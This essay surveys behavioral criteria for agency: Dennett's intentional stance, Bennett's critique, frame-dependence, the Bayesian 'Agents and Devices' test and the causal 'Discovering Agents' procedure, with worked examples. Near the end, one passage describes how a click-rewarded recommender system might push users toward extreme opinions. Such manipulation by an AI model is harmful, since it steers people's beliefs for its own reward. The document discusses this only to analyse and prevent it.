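# Behavioral criteria for agency: the intentional stance, "Agents and Devices" and "Discovering Agents"

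## What does it mean to call something an agent because of how it behaves?

In philosophy and artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that acts in pursuit of goals. People are the standard example. The word is harder to apply to dogs, ants, chess programs and thermostats, which all behave more or less as if they were pursuing a goal. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) traces a long disagreement over the simplest cases. Some writers count thermostats and guided torpedoes as agents, while others hold that such devices only behave in some ways as if they were agents.

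One way to decide whether a system is an agent is to examine its architecture, or internal organization. On this approach, an agent is a system with the right architecture, which might include a model of the world, a stored goal, or a search over possible plans. A behavioral criterion instead uses only what the system does, or what it would do in other situations. It therefore classifies two systems the same way if they would act alike in every situation, even if they are built differently.

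A system's policy is the rule, possibly random, that gives its action in each situation. A utility function scores outcomes by how well they meet a goal. A thermostat's policy is to turn the boiler on when the room is cold and off when it is warm, and an observer could attribute to the thermostat a utility function that scores a room higher the closer it is to 20 degrees. Anyone can check the policy by watching the thermostat, but the observer supplies the utility function to make sense of the policy. Much of the argument over behavioral criteria is about when an observer is justified in attributing one.

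The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that a system counts as an agent if treating it as a rational agent is a good way to predict it. Two criteria proposed decades later are more mathematical. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) calculate the probability that a system is an agent given its behavior, and Kenton and colleagues (2022) ask whether it would act differently if its actions had different effects. Most of the objections to behavioral criteria first arose as objections to Dennett's.

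### Three ways to predict a chess computer

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) described three ways someone playing against a chess computer might predict its next move, which he called stances.

From the physical stance, the player predicts the machine's reply from its physical makeup and the laws of physics, tracing the electrical energy of each input through the circuits until the machine prints its reply. This would work in principle, but in practice there are far too many variables. People mostly use the physical stance on computers when something has gone wrong, such as when a machine doesn't answer because it is unplugged.

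Someone who takes the design stance ignores the machine's physics and assumes that it works as its makers intended. A chess player who has the program can predict its move by following its instructions by hand. People take the same stance toward an alarm clock when they expect it to ring at the set time without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. But Dennett thought that even in 1971 the best chess programs had become too complex for their designers to predict this way.

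That leaves the intentional stance: treat the machine as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and ask what such an agent would do.

A decade later, Dennett (1981) spelled out the steps in *True Believers*, which can be illustrated with a chess computer. Suppose a player has left a knight where the computer could capture it. The player first decides to treat the computer as rational, then works out what beliefs it ought to have, given its position in the world and its purpose. Dennett's working rule is to attribute all the truths that are relevant to the system's interests and that its experience has made available. Here, those are the rules, the position of every piece, and the likely consequences of each exchange. The player then works out what desires the computer ought to have, which are to win and, as a means to winning, to keep its valuable pieces. If capturing the knight would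 open a line of play in which the computer loses a rook, the player predicts that the computer will leave the knight alone, because a rational opponent who knew this and wanted to keep the rook would do so. The player can make this prediction without knowing anything about the computer's circuits or code.

The intentional stance often narrows the options without predicting a single move. Dennett says that a typical chess position has very many legal moves but perhaps only half a dozen worth considering. The stance also starts by assuming perfect rationality, which no real system has, so the observer has to revise that assumption downward. When a prediction fails, people tend to first adjust the beliefs they attributed to the system (perhaps the machine cannot see that many moves ahead) or the relative weight of its goals, and they question its rationality only as a last resort. This flexibility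 makes the stance usable on imperfect creatures, but it also raises the worry that with enough adjusting the stance could fit anything.

In 1971 Dennett claimed only that the stance works on chess computers, and set aside whether they really have beliefs. But *True Believers* argues that to be a believer just is to be a system whose behavior is "reliably and voluminously predictable via the intentional strategy." Dennett saw no point in first separating systems that really have beliefs and desires from those that are merely convenient to treat that way, since the sorting would either never end or end by decree. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) applies a weaker form of this criterion to current AI systems, on which the usefulness of describing a system as an agent is at least good evidence that it is one.

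### The lectern and the thermostat

If predictability is enough to make something an agent, it is unclear what would fail to qualify. Dennett raised this problem himself, using the lectern in the room where he was speaking as an example. Suppose the lectern believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does, so the prediction is reliably correct.

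McGregor and colleagues have since proved that this problem extends to every deterministic policy, meaning any policy that always gives the same action after the same history of inputs. For each such policy, there is some combination of goal and believed-in environment for which only that policy is optimal. They construct this combination by assuming the system believes that any departure from what it actually does would instantly and permanently ruin its chances of success. Given that belief, acting as it does is the only rational course. Even a lectern's behavior is optimal in this sense, and so is that of a machine with randomly wired controls, provided the wiring never changes. McGregor and colleagues call the theorem a no-go result "in a sense," since it means that nobody can detect agents just by checking whether their behavior is optimal for something.

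Dennett does not dispute that the story about the lectern fits, but he objects that it gives people no predictive power they lacked before. They already knew that the lectern would do nothing, and they picked its belief and desire afterward to match. A chess player, by contrast, attributes to the computer the beliefs and desires it ought to have before finding out what it does. The same objection also defeats the ruinous-departure recipe, which an observer can apply only after learning the whole policy. McGregor and colleagues accept that their framework lacks this part of Dennett's view. It identifies the attributions that are consistent with the behavior but cannot rank them by usefulness.

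The thermostat is a harder case, because ascribing beliefs and desires to it helps a little with prediction. Someone who knows nothing about the wiring can say that the thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees and believes it is colder than that, and correctly expect the boiler to come on. Dennett counts the thermostat among the things that have beliefs and desires, but as about the most degenerate case worth discussing. One might grant it half a dozen beliefs and fewer desires, and even those have little content, because it has no concept of heat. The same control mechanism would regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to different equipment. Dennett sees the difference between a thermostat and a human being as enormous, but still one of degree.

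The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who counted himself in Dennett's camp, thought Dennett's criterion attributed goals to too many things. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, he argues that a single mechanical explanation covers everything the thermostat does that invites talk of goals. The switch closes when its temperature falls to 66 degrees Fahrenheit and opens when it rises to 70, and we can say this without mentioning 68 degrees as a goal. Bennett holds that when one mechanical account covers all the same cases as the intentional account, we should prefer the mechanical one, and the intentional one is false, however stimulating it may be to think about.

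The thermostat fails a requirement that Bennett calls the unity condition. Intentional explanation is legitimate when it groups together episodes that no single mechanical generalization would. For example, an animal may get its food by running, digging, climbing or swimming, prompted by a smell or a sound. Each episode has its own physiological explanation, probably a deeper and more precise one than "it wanted food." But physiology gives no reason to group these episodes and leave out others. The intentional account does, and it supports predictions, such as that the animal will go after a particular rabbit somehow. A chameleon catching flies looks like a similar case, but if we learned that a simple causal link runs from the fly's position to the tongue's movement, most people would react with "Oh, so that's all it was!" Bennett takes the naturalness of that reaction as evidence for the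 unity condition.

The condition comes in degrees, with thousands of underlying mechanisms at one end and a single one at the other. It depends on how many mechanisms exist, not how many are known, so an animal doesn't lose its beliefs when an observer learns more about how it works. Although the condition is about mechanisms, an experimenter can investigate it largely from outside, because Bennett's working test is whether one kind of sensory input always goes with one kind of movement. It is less obvious how the test applies to a chess computer. The whole program is in a sense one rule leading from positions to moves. But the positions in which a strong program declines a knight probably have little in common except that taking it would be a bad idea, and on that reading the computer meets the condition, unlike the thermostat.

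Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, urged Dennett to make the unity condition official doctrine, arguing that this would save him from "skidding down to where the thermostats are." Dennett (1993) rejected the suggestion in his reply, *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*. He said that a concept one theorist finds unifying may strike another as inflated shorthand for a list of separate reflexes. "Seeking food", for example, might name a real unity or merely abbreviate the list. He added that no system, human beings included, tracks what is appropriate in a fully principled way, and that systems only approximate this ideal to varying degrees.

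Dennett seems right on this last point, but it weakens Bennett's position less than Dennett supposed, because Bennett had already conceded that the matter is one of degree. Bennett's lasting contribution is to ask whether an intentional description captures anything that an equally short mechanical description leaves out, rather than only whether it predicts behavior. An intentional description of a thermostat does predict its behavior, but it captures nothing that the mechanical one misses. Bennett's question is much closer to what people doubt when they doubt that thermostats want things.

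### Does the verdict depend on who is looking?

Dennett's reply about the lectern appealed to what "we" could already predict, which invites the further objection that agency would then depend on who is predicting. An engineer can predict a thermostat without the intentional stance, but a homeowner may find the stance helpful. If usefulness decides the matter, the thermostat would seem to be an agent for the homeowner but not for the engineer. Dennett came close to saying this in 1971, when he wrote that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to explain and predict it. Ten years later he admitted that he had sometimes invited this reading and now wanted to discourage it.

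The philosopher Robert Nozick illustrated the objection by imagining Martians who are extremely good at physics. They can predict the closing Dow Jones average days ahead by tracking every particle on Wall Street, without treating any broker as someone who wants or believes anything. If agency lies in the usefulness of the intentional stance, then for the Martians there are no agents on Earth.

Dennett answers that such Martians would predict everything and still miss something objective. If they watched a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors, they would foresee the exact motion of the finger that dials and the exact vibration of the vocal cords. But they would not see that the broker could have placed the order with indefinitely many other motions and sounds, and that the effect on the market would have been about the same. The belief and the desire behind the order pick out what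 all those alternatives have in common, which a physical description of the one that happened does not do.

Dennett adds a contest in which a Martian and an Earthling both listen as Mrs. Gardner answers the telephone. Her husband is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and she asks him to pick up some wine on the way. The Earthling predicts that a car will pull into the drive with two people in it, one of them holding a bottle. The Martian reaches the same prediction by calculating every turn and near-collision on the route, and the Earthling's success with so little information looks like magic to him. A member of Dennett's audience in Oxford objected that the Martian could include the Earthling in the calculation, and then the prediction would not surprise him. Dennett agreed, but said the Martian still could not explain how a lump of matter so isolated from the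 events had produced a true sentence about them.

So on Dennett's view, people are free to adopt the stance or not, but how well it works for those who do is an objective fact. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) tried to say more exactly what kind of fact. Listing every dot in a picture made of 900 black or white dots takes 900 bits. If the dots form five black bars with a few stray specks, a shorter message can give the rule for the bars and list the exceptions. Dennett proposes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than the dot-by-dot list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it." The last clause answers Nozick, because the short description exists even if the Martians never look for it.

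His best illustration uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one fixed rule. Anyone can predict the grid as the Martian would, cell by cell, because the rule determines every cell and nothing is hidden. Yet in principle, someone could build a chess-playing computer out of these cells. The grid's own structure would then let an observer who recognized the computer predict its next move by thinking about chess, instead of updating a few trillion cells through hundreds of thousands of generations.

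In the same essay, Dennett imagines two people, Brown and Jones, who attribute different beliefs and desires to a woman named Ella, each allowing for some rate of error. Both could predict her behavior well over the long run and still disagree about a particular case, even about whether she will kill herself. Dennett concedes that there may then be no deeper fact about which set is really hers, and that the choice between the two patterns would be "up to the observer." He is thus an objectivist about whether there is a pattern, but less so about which pattern to use. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025), a formal work in the same tradition, gives the observer a larger role. It treats a system's goals and beliefs as belonging to the observer as much as to the system, so another observer might attribute different ones.

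### Agency relative to a reference frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that any measurement of a system's agency has to be relative to a reference frame. Motion is similarly relative in physics, where a passenger sitting on a train is at rest relative to the carriage but moving relative to the platform.

On a definition common in philosophy and biology, an agent has a boundary separating it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to pursue that goal. A frame is a set of four commitments for applying this definition, one for each property. The first is where the system ends and its environment begins. The second is what to use, such as a set of causal variables, in deciding whether an action originates inside the system. The third is a principle for telling meaningful goals from meaningless ones,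 and the fourth is which changes in behavior count as adapting.

Abel and colleagues apply this argument to the requirement of a goal, which they call normativity. Every system with outputs can be described as goal-directed. A broken thermostat that sets the room to 20 degrees whatever happens can be said to have the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees. A rock can be said to have the goal of rolling downhill, or of convincing all observers that it is a rock. The same problem arises mathematically when researchers try to infer a system's rewards from its behavior. If the reward is zero for every outcome, all policies earn the same, so whatever the system does is optimal. Behavior alone can therefore never rule out this empty goal. To rule it out, researchers add a principle, such as a preference for simple explanations, or Dennett's question of how useful it is to describe the system as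 having goals. This principle is part of the frame rather than the system's behavior, and Abel and colleagues call the choice of it arbitrary.

Dennett could accept much of this. His lectern example also shows that anything can be described as goal-directed, and he agrees that the observer must bring something to the data. Agency can be relative to a frame without being a matter of opinion, just as the passenger's speed relative to the platform is objective. Abel and colleagues even suggest that the intentional stance could become a rule for choosing frames, favoring those that predict or explain best.

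The real conflict is over whether the principle used to screen out empty goals is "arbitrary." In physics, no frame of reference is better than another. But needing some principle to screen out empty goals doesn't make all such principles equally good, and Dennett has a reason to think they are not. Someone who predicts people's behavior from their beliefs and desires will win bets against someone who uses astrology. Someone who credits a rock with the wish to seem like a rock will predict no better than someone who knows that rocks roll downhill. For anyone whose purpose is prediction, facts about the world determine which of these methods give an advantage.

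Dennett's reply cannot remove the dependence on a purpose, or on decisions about how detailed the predictions should be and how much error to accept for the sake of simplicity, as the case of Brown and Jones already shows. He also takes for granted which object is under discussion, whereas Abel and colleagues begin by asking whether the system is the switch on the wall alone or the switch together with the boiler and the room. Their claim holds up on these points, though they present it as a philosophical argument and have not yet defined a frame mathematically or proved the result. Dennett's test also doesn't specify how large a predictive advantage a system must offer before it counts as an agent, or which rival description should be the baseline.

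## Can the probability that a system is an agent be calculated from what it did?

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) supplied both a baseline and a way to measure the advantage, by comparing two kinds of description. The paper calls a system a device if the observer describes it directly by how its inputs map to outputs, which is its version of the physical stance. It calls the system an agent if the observer describes it by a goal and expects it to do what serves that goal. The paper then applies Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, to a record of what the system did to calculate the probability that it is an agent.

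Newton's laws predict a falling stone's path directly, whereas saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves its parabolic path to be explained. A thermostat is a borderline case, because its mechanical rule and its goal take about equally long to state. The policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, plays well even without looking ahead. A mechanical description of it would be mostly a long list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" takes a few words. Orseau and colleagues conclude that there can be strong reason to take the intentional stance even toward a system that only reacts to its current situation.

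### The two descriptions

The observer sees a sequence of inputs and outputs but doesn't know which device or goal could explain the outputs, so the observer considers many of each.

Each candidate device is a rule that gives the probability of every output after any history. The observer gives each rule a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and calculates the probability of the observed outputs under that rule. The weighted average of these probabilities is the device likelihood, M_d.

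On the agent side, each candidate is a goal, expressed as a utility function. To predict actions from a goal, the observer needs a model of the environment to work out the best actions at each step. Since real agents make mistakes, a candidate agent takes one of the best actions except when it errs, which happens with a fixed probability called its error rate. The observer doesn't know the error rate either, so it averages over every value from 0 to 1. The weighted average over all the goals is the agent likelihood, M_g.

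If the observer starts out thinking that agent and device are equally probable, then

P(agent | behavior) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

### A worked example

The following example illustrates the formulas and is not a result from the paper. A system has four possible moves and makes the same one ten times in the same context. The observer considers four goals and gives each a weight of 1/4. This move is always the only best move for one of the goals and never a best move for the other three.

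If the system has the goal that fits, all ten of its moves were the best ones. The probability of this, averaged over all error rates, is 1/11, and multiplying by the goal's weight of 1/4 gives 1/44. The other three goals add almost nothing, because a system with one of those goals would have had to make the same mistake ten times. So M_g is about 1/44.

For devices, the paper's formula starts from the assumption that every way of dividing the probability among the four moves is equally plausible. It gives

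M_d = (3! × 10!) / 13! = 6/1716 = 1/286.

The probability that the system is an agent is therefore (1/44) / (1/44 + 1/286), or about 0.87.

The agent description does better because it leaves the observer less to learn. Once the observer has the right goal, only the error rate is unknown, and the predicted probability of another best move rises from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and eventually to 10/11. Under the device description, the observer has to learn from scratch which of four moves the system favors, so the probability starts at 1/4 and rises to 2/5, 3/6 and eventually 10/13.

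The gap is much wider if the ten best moves come in ten different contexts. A device's behavior in one context doesn't help predict its behavior in another, so M_d falls to (1/4)^10, or about one in a million, while M_g is still about 1/44. This is close to a numerical version of Bennett's unity condition, which justifies attributing a goal when it explains together episodes that would otherwise each need a separate rule.

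### The balloon experiment

Orseau and colleagues tested their method in a grid world, a simple maze of square cells containing walls and four colored balloons. The system was a triangle that could move up, down, left or right, and the experimenters chose its path. The candidate devices responded only to the kind of cell directly ahead and the triangle's last move, which together give 24 possible contexts. Each candidate agent had the goal of reaching one of the balloons.

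The paper reports negative log likelihoods, meaning the natural logarithm of each likelihood with the sign reversed. Lower numbers are better, and a description whose number is lower by 1 makes the path about 2.7 times as probable.

| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Taking a roundabout route to a balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 |
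| Changing goals midway | 64.49 | 30.30 if agents may switch goals, 92.14 if not |
| Moving at random | 141.64 | 144.11 |

The device description fits running in circles far better, because circling is easy to describe as a set of reactions and makes little sense as a way of reaching any balloon. For the triangle that went straight to a balloon, the agent description makes the path more than 900 times as probable as the device description does. The agent description also fits the roundabout route better, even though that route took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough. Orseau and colleagues explain that the balloon it led to was hard to reach, which made up for the wasted moves.

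The test classified a triangle that followed the walls as a device. According to Orseau and colleagues, the triangle seems to lose its agency once someone describes it with the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right," though an onlooker might have said that it wanted to avoid walls. Bennett predicted much the same reaction to the chameleon. But avoiding walls was not one of the four goals on the list, so the test could not have classified the triangle as an agent with that goal anyway.

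The triangle that changed goals headed for one balloon, turned away before reaching it and went to another. People often do this, so Orseau and colleagues added a version in which an agent may switch goals, with a probability of 1/(t+1) at step t. If switching is allowed, the path is hundreds of trillions of times as probable under the agent description as under the device description. Without switching, it is about a trillion times as probable under the device description. The result for the same path therefore depends on what the observer assumes an agent can do.

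For the random path, the formula gives a probability of 0.92 that the triangle is a device. The formula only compares two descriptions, so it can give one of them a high probability even when both fit the path poorly. Giving each of the 100 moves a probability of 1/4 would have scored 138.63, which is better than the score of either description.

### How much depends on the prior?

The assumption of even starting odds matters least. In the worked example, an observer who started with a 10% probability of agency would end up at 42% instead of 87%, but more moves of the same kind would soon bring the two probabilities close together.

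The choice of candidates matters more. If the observer had considered 26 goals instead of four, and still only one of them fit, M_g would have fallen to 1/286 and the probability of agency to one half. The result also depends on how the formula weights possible devices. Many people would be surprised that ten identical moves in a row count as evidence of agency, because they look like the output of a very simple mechanism. They count partly because the formula gives no extra weight to simple rules such as "keep going."

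"Agents and Devices" does favor simplicity in its general theory. The device side includes every rule that a computer could follow, and a rule whose description takes L bits gets a weight of 2^(−L). Goals can be weighted the same way. This is a version of Solomonoff's prior, which ignores how long a program takes to run. The device side therefore includes a general planner, a program that takes in a goal and works out what to do. Any agent then has a device description that is longer than its agent description only by the length of the planner. This limits how much more probable the agent description can become than the device description, however long the record of behavior.

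The speed prior, a variant that observers can compute, also penalizes programs for running time. A device that plans is slow, so it gets little weight, and the limit mostly disappears. But this creates the opposite problem, because the prior penalizes planning only in devices. On the agent side, the observer finds the best actions with the Bellman equation, a standard method that values each action by what it leads to, and the prior doesn't count that computation. Any deterministic device can also be described as an agent whose utility function rewards exactly what the device does. The observer can always switch to that description to avoid the penalty, so everything may look like an agent.

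To compensate, Orseau and colleagues suggest lowering the weight of a goal from 2^(−L) to 2^(−2L). A goal that takes 10 bits to describe would then have a weight of about one in a million instead of one in a thousand. This correction seems to work in the right direction, since it reduces the weight of long, contrived goals more than that of short ones like winning at Go. But the paper gives the factor of two only as an example and doesn't derive it, and the balloon experiment used neither prior.

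In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor (who also co-wrote *Agents and Devices*), timorl and Virgo (2025) say their work calls into question whether anyone can tell agents from non-agents in this way, even in principle. They prove that every deterministic policy is uniquely optimal for some goal. This doesn't refute the calculation, which also weights each goal by how plausible it was beforehand. But it does show how much the result depends on those weights. They are an example of the principle that Abel and colleagues think any measurement of agency needs in order to rule out empty goals.

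Orseau and colleagues would probably agree. They call their definition relative and the result a subjective probability, which reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge. They go beyond Dennett by requiring observers to write down their assumptions, so two people who disagree about a system can find out whether they disagree about its goals, its environment or the weights.

### From a probability to a degree

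A probability of 0.87 measures how sure the observer is that the system is an agent, not how much agency the system has. A longer record of the same behavior would push it toward 1. Many researchers think that agency itself comes in degrees. *Math for AI safety* (2026) shares this view and says that a precise definition of an AI system's goals and beliefs is still to come.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, noted that Orseau and colleagues had tested their method only in small grid worlds, and proposed a ratio that they hoped would be easier to estimate. Suppose someone picks a reward function at random and finds a near-optimal policy for it. The ratio compares the probability of getting a given policy this way with the probability of getting it by picking a policy at random. In small artificial environments, policies with higher ratios tended to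 stay put less often and to keep more options available.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) also uses randomness as the baseline. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, is how much better a goal predicts behavior than random guessing does. In its example, a mouse is in the middle of a grid, with cheese to its left or right. The mouse can tell where the cheese is and moves toward it 80% of the time.

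The observer first chooses a utility function, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. A mouse with this goal could be skilled or clumsy, so the observer considers every rate of success that is possible. For each rate, the observer takes the policy that achieves it and is otherwise as random as possible (entropy is a measure of randomness), to avoid assuming anything more about the mouse. The observer then picks whichever of these policies best predicts the real mouse. Here it is the one that goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. The score is the average logarithm of the probability that this policy gives to the mouse's moves, minus the same figure for a coin toss:

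(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two moves. So does a mouse that always runs away from the cheese, since knowing its goal makes it just as predictable. A mouse that moves at random scores 0. The maximum rises with the number of decisions, so the score is more like an amount of evidence than a percentage.

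The measure compares a system's behavior with coin tosses, not with a device description. A thermostat that always chooses correctly between heating and not heating would therefore score 0.69, the same as the perfect mouse. The measure can't test Bennett's objection that a mechanical account explains such a simple system just as well.

The score also depends heavily on which variables the utility function is about. If they include the system's own actions, any deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because some utility function rewards exactly those actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is toward the text it outputs, since a goal of producing that text would fit whatever it wrote. An informative test would have to use something the text affects, such as what a reader does next. But if the observer leaves out the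 variable that the system is actually steering, the score may be misleadingly low, and MacDermott and colleagues warn against treating a lack of evidence for goal-directedness as evidence that it is absent.

### What does the mouse want?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In one example, the mouse is in a grid with no cheese. No strategy is better than any other at getting cheese, so wandering can't be distinguished from pursuing it. The measure therefore seems to count every system as directed toward anything it can't influence.

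MacDermott and colleagues had already proved a theorem that covers this case: if a system's actions cannot affect a utility function, its score for that function is 0. Every policy then does equally well, so the most random of them is pure guessing, which cannot predict the system's actions any better than pure guessing does. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the score is 0, but reply that 0 is also the highest score any mouse could get in that grid, so every mouse is equally goal-directed toward the missing cheese. This is true, but it is a weak objection to a measure of evidence, because watching a mouse where there is no cheese reveals nothing about whether it wants any.

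They are less sure that the theorem covers a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it moves, because one could model its moves as affecting the route. But the reasoning behind the theorem still applies. If the utility function depends only on whether the mouse ends up in the hole, every policy does equally well and the score is 0.

The theorem doesn't help with their objection about the level of detail at which an observer describes a goal. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, or any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It might want to eat the cheese now or to claim it for later. An experimenter could distinguish some of these goals by changing the cheese or the grid, but finer distinctions will always remain untested.

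MacDermott and colleagues' own results support this. In one experiment, they took an optimal policy for reaching any of four goal squares in a windy grid. It scored 18.9 for that goal, but 35.4 when they searched for other utility functions that might fit, because the policy always headed for the nearest goal squares and so looked strongly directed toward those in particular. They also proved that when a system can affect an end only through certain means, it scores at least as high for the means as for the end. If the mouse can affect its hunger only by getting the cheese, its score for wanting to be full can never exceed its score for wanting the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues see this as an advantage, since researchers don't have to look far into the future to find signs of a goal, but it also means that a high score doesn't identify the goal.

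The same ambiguity arises with language models. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B navigate to a goal square in grids that also contained a useless key. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were toward it. The researchers suspect that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. The moves alone fit either one goal pursued with occasional errors or two goals of different strengths.

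## Would the system act differently if its actions had different effects?

Suppose a rock rolls into a pipe and happens to be the right size to block it. If we treat the rock as having the goal of stopping the water, it achieves that goal as well as any rock could. But the same rock would have let water through a wider pipe. By contrast, a firm that sets its price to maximize profit would probably change that price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) use this contrast to separate agents from things whose behavior is optimal by accident.

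The rock example also counts against the Bayesian test of Orseau and colleagues, which Kenton and colleagues interpret as measuring how much a goal can compress (shorten) a description of the system's behavior. The test uses only what the system actually did, so an observer may mistake a lucky fit for the pursuit of a goal. It rated the system that made the same move ten times as a likely agent, although nobody had checked whether that system would ever move differently. Orseau and colleagues can partly answer this objection, because an observer who gives more weight to simple devices will describe the rock as something that just sits there. But the observer could still mistake a complicated mechanism that happens to produce a good result for an agent.

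The other objection is that compression can't reveal an agent when the choice is very simple. A system that chooses once between left and right has only two possible behaviors, and one bit is enough to record which one occurred. No goal could describe the behavior more briefly. But we can still ask whether the system would have gone left if left had been the better choice.

Kenton and colleagues therefore define agents as systems that would adapt their policies if their actions affected the world differently. They offer this as either an alternative to Dennett's intentional stance or an elaboration of it, depending on how one reads Dennett. An observer can apply the definition without looking inside the system, but needs more than a record of its past behavior. The observer must either change the effects of the system's actions and see whether it adapts, or know enough about the system to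 predict whether it would.

### A mouse on ice

In the paper's main example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The probability that going right gets the mouse the cheese is

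0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

Going left succeeds only 30% of the time, so a mouse that wants cheese and knows the odds goes right. If the experimenter puts the cheese on the left with probability 0.9, going right succeeds 30% of the time, and a mouse that knows this switches to going left. Changing the ice can also change the mouse's choice. If the mouse slides the wrong way three times out of four, its best choice is to set off away from the cheese.

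| Chance that going right gets the cheese | Cheese usually on the right | Cheese usually on the left |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse usually goes where it intends | 70% | 30% |
| Mouse usually slides the opposite way | 30% | 70% |

The model has three ordinary variables: the direction the mouse chooses, the square it ends up in, and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a mechanism variable, which governs how it gets its value. The mechanism for the direction is the mouse's policy, the mechanism for the square is how the ice makes the mouse slip, and the mechanism for getting the cheese is the odds that the cheese is on each side. When the experimenter moves the cheese and the mouse switches sides, the mouse's policy has changed in response to a change in the cheese mechanism.

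The mouse will adapt only if it has some way to find out that the odds have changed. If the experimenter secretly changes them for a single run, the mouse will go right as usual, with a 30% chance of success. Its failure to adapt is no evidence against its being an agent, because even a perfectly rational mouse would go right. Kenton and colleagues imagine that the mouse returns to the grid many times and learns only from earlier runs. A change that lasts through every run is a change to a mechanism, and the experimenter measures the mouse's new policy once it has finished learning. A change to one later run affects only the ordinary variables in that run, and the mouse cannot adapt to it.

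### Telling goals from means

The procedure for finding agents starts with a list of variables and their mechanisms. The experimenter varies one mechanism, holds all but one of the others fixed, and records whether the remaining one responds. Repeating this for every pair shows which mechanisms depend directly on which. The mouse's policy responds to the ice and to the odds for the cheese, but neither of those responds to the policy.

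So far, the mouse might care about getting cheese or about being in a particular square. The experimenter can test this by cutting the connection between the two, for example by giving the mouse cheese half the time wherever it ends up. Once the mouse has learned this, it has no reason to respond to how slippery the ice is, and its policy stops doing so, which shows that its position was only a means to getting cheese. Getting cheese has no effects in the model, so there is no further connection to cut, and the policy's response to the odds of getting cheese marks it as a final goal.

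The experimenter also has to check that the mouse responds because of what its choice achieves. A barometer needle responds to air pressure, but it would move in the same way if nothing depended on where it pointed. To test the mouse, the experimenter makes its choice ineffective, perhaps by carrying the mouse to a random square whichever way it sets off. If the mouse's policy still changed whenever the cheese moved, something other than the pursuit of cheese would have to explain the change.

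If the mouse passes both checks, the experimenter labels its direction a decision and getting the cheese a utility. Other variables, such as the mouse's position, are chance variables. Decisions and utilities linked in this way belong to the same agent. The experimenter checks only whether the policy changed, not whether it improved, so a mouse that always tried to avoid the cheese would get the same labels.

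Kenton and colleagues apply this reasoning to a proposal for stopping recommender systems from manipulating people. A system rewarded for clicks might push users toward extreme opinions, which make their clicks easier to predict. Under the proposal, developers would instead reward the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. A diagram of the ordinary variables suggests that the system would gain nothing by changing anyone's mind. But developers usually build such user models from past clicks, so if people started reacting differently to recommendations, the predictions would change, and so would the system's policy. The system would then be adapting to how its recommendations change people, which Kenton and colleagues treat as a sign that it is influencing them in a goal-directed way.

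### How much does the theorem presuppose?

Kenton and colleagues prove that, under five assumptions, the procedure correctly identifies every decision and utility and which agent each belongs to. In words, the assumptions are:

- Whatever the experimenter changes, every agent chooses the policy that is best for it, given what the other agents do.
- An agent that has several equally good policies always picks the same one, so it never switches for no reason.
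- Only decisions respond to other mechanisms in the way that passes both checks.
- The experimenter can make any variable depend on its immediate causes in any way.
- Each agent's decisions affect its own utilities, and no chain of such effects links one agent's decisions and utilities to another's.

The theorem assumes that a system already consists of ideal agents and ordinary mechanisms, and it guarantees that the procedure can tell them apart. It doesn't establish that something labeled a decision belongs to an agent in a system that doesn't fit this description, because the third assumption rules out such false positives.

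No real mouse is an ideal agent, but the procedure can still be useful without the full guarantee. According to Kenton and colleagues, it will find a decision under two weaker conditions. First, the variables must include the agent's goal, or a step toward it, that matters enough to the agent to shape its behavior. Second, the experimenter must be able to make changes that alter the best policy and that the agent can respond to. Under these conditions, the procedure may also label some things as decisions that are not. The definition requires only that the system adapt, so a mouse that switches sides slowly or unreliably could still qualify as an agent.

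Requiring adaptation also solves the problem of the empty goal, which fits any behavior because it scores every outcome the same. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) calls an agent non-trivial only if its behavior differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms. The rock in the pipe can have the empty goal, but it fails this requirement.

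The choice of variables is a harder problem, because the modeler has to make it before the first experiment. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a designer's blueprint for a thermometer, the finished thermometer, and whether its readings are correct. With all three in the model, the blueprint is a decision and correct readings are the utility. If the modeler leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision, since a change in the temperature scale would have led to a different thermometer. If the modeler leaves out only the readings, the blueprint is still a decision, but the thermometer becomes the utility.

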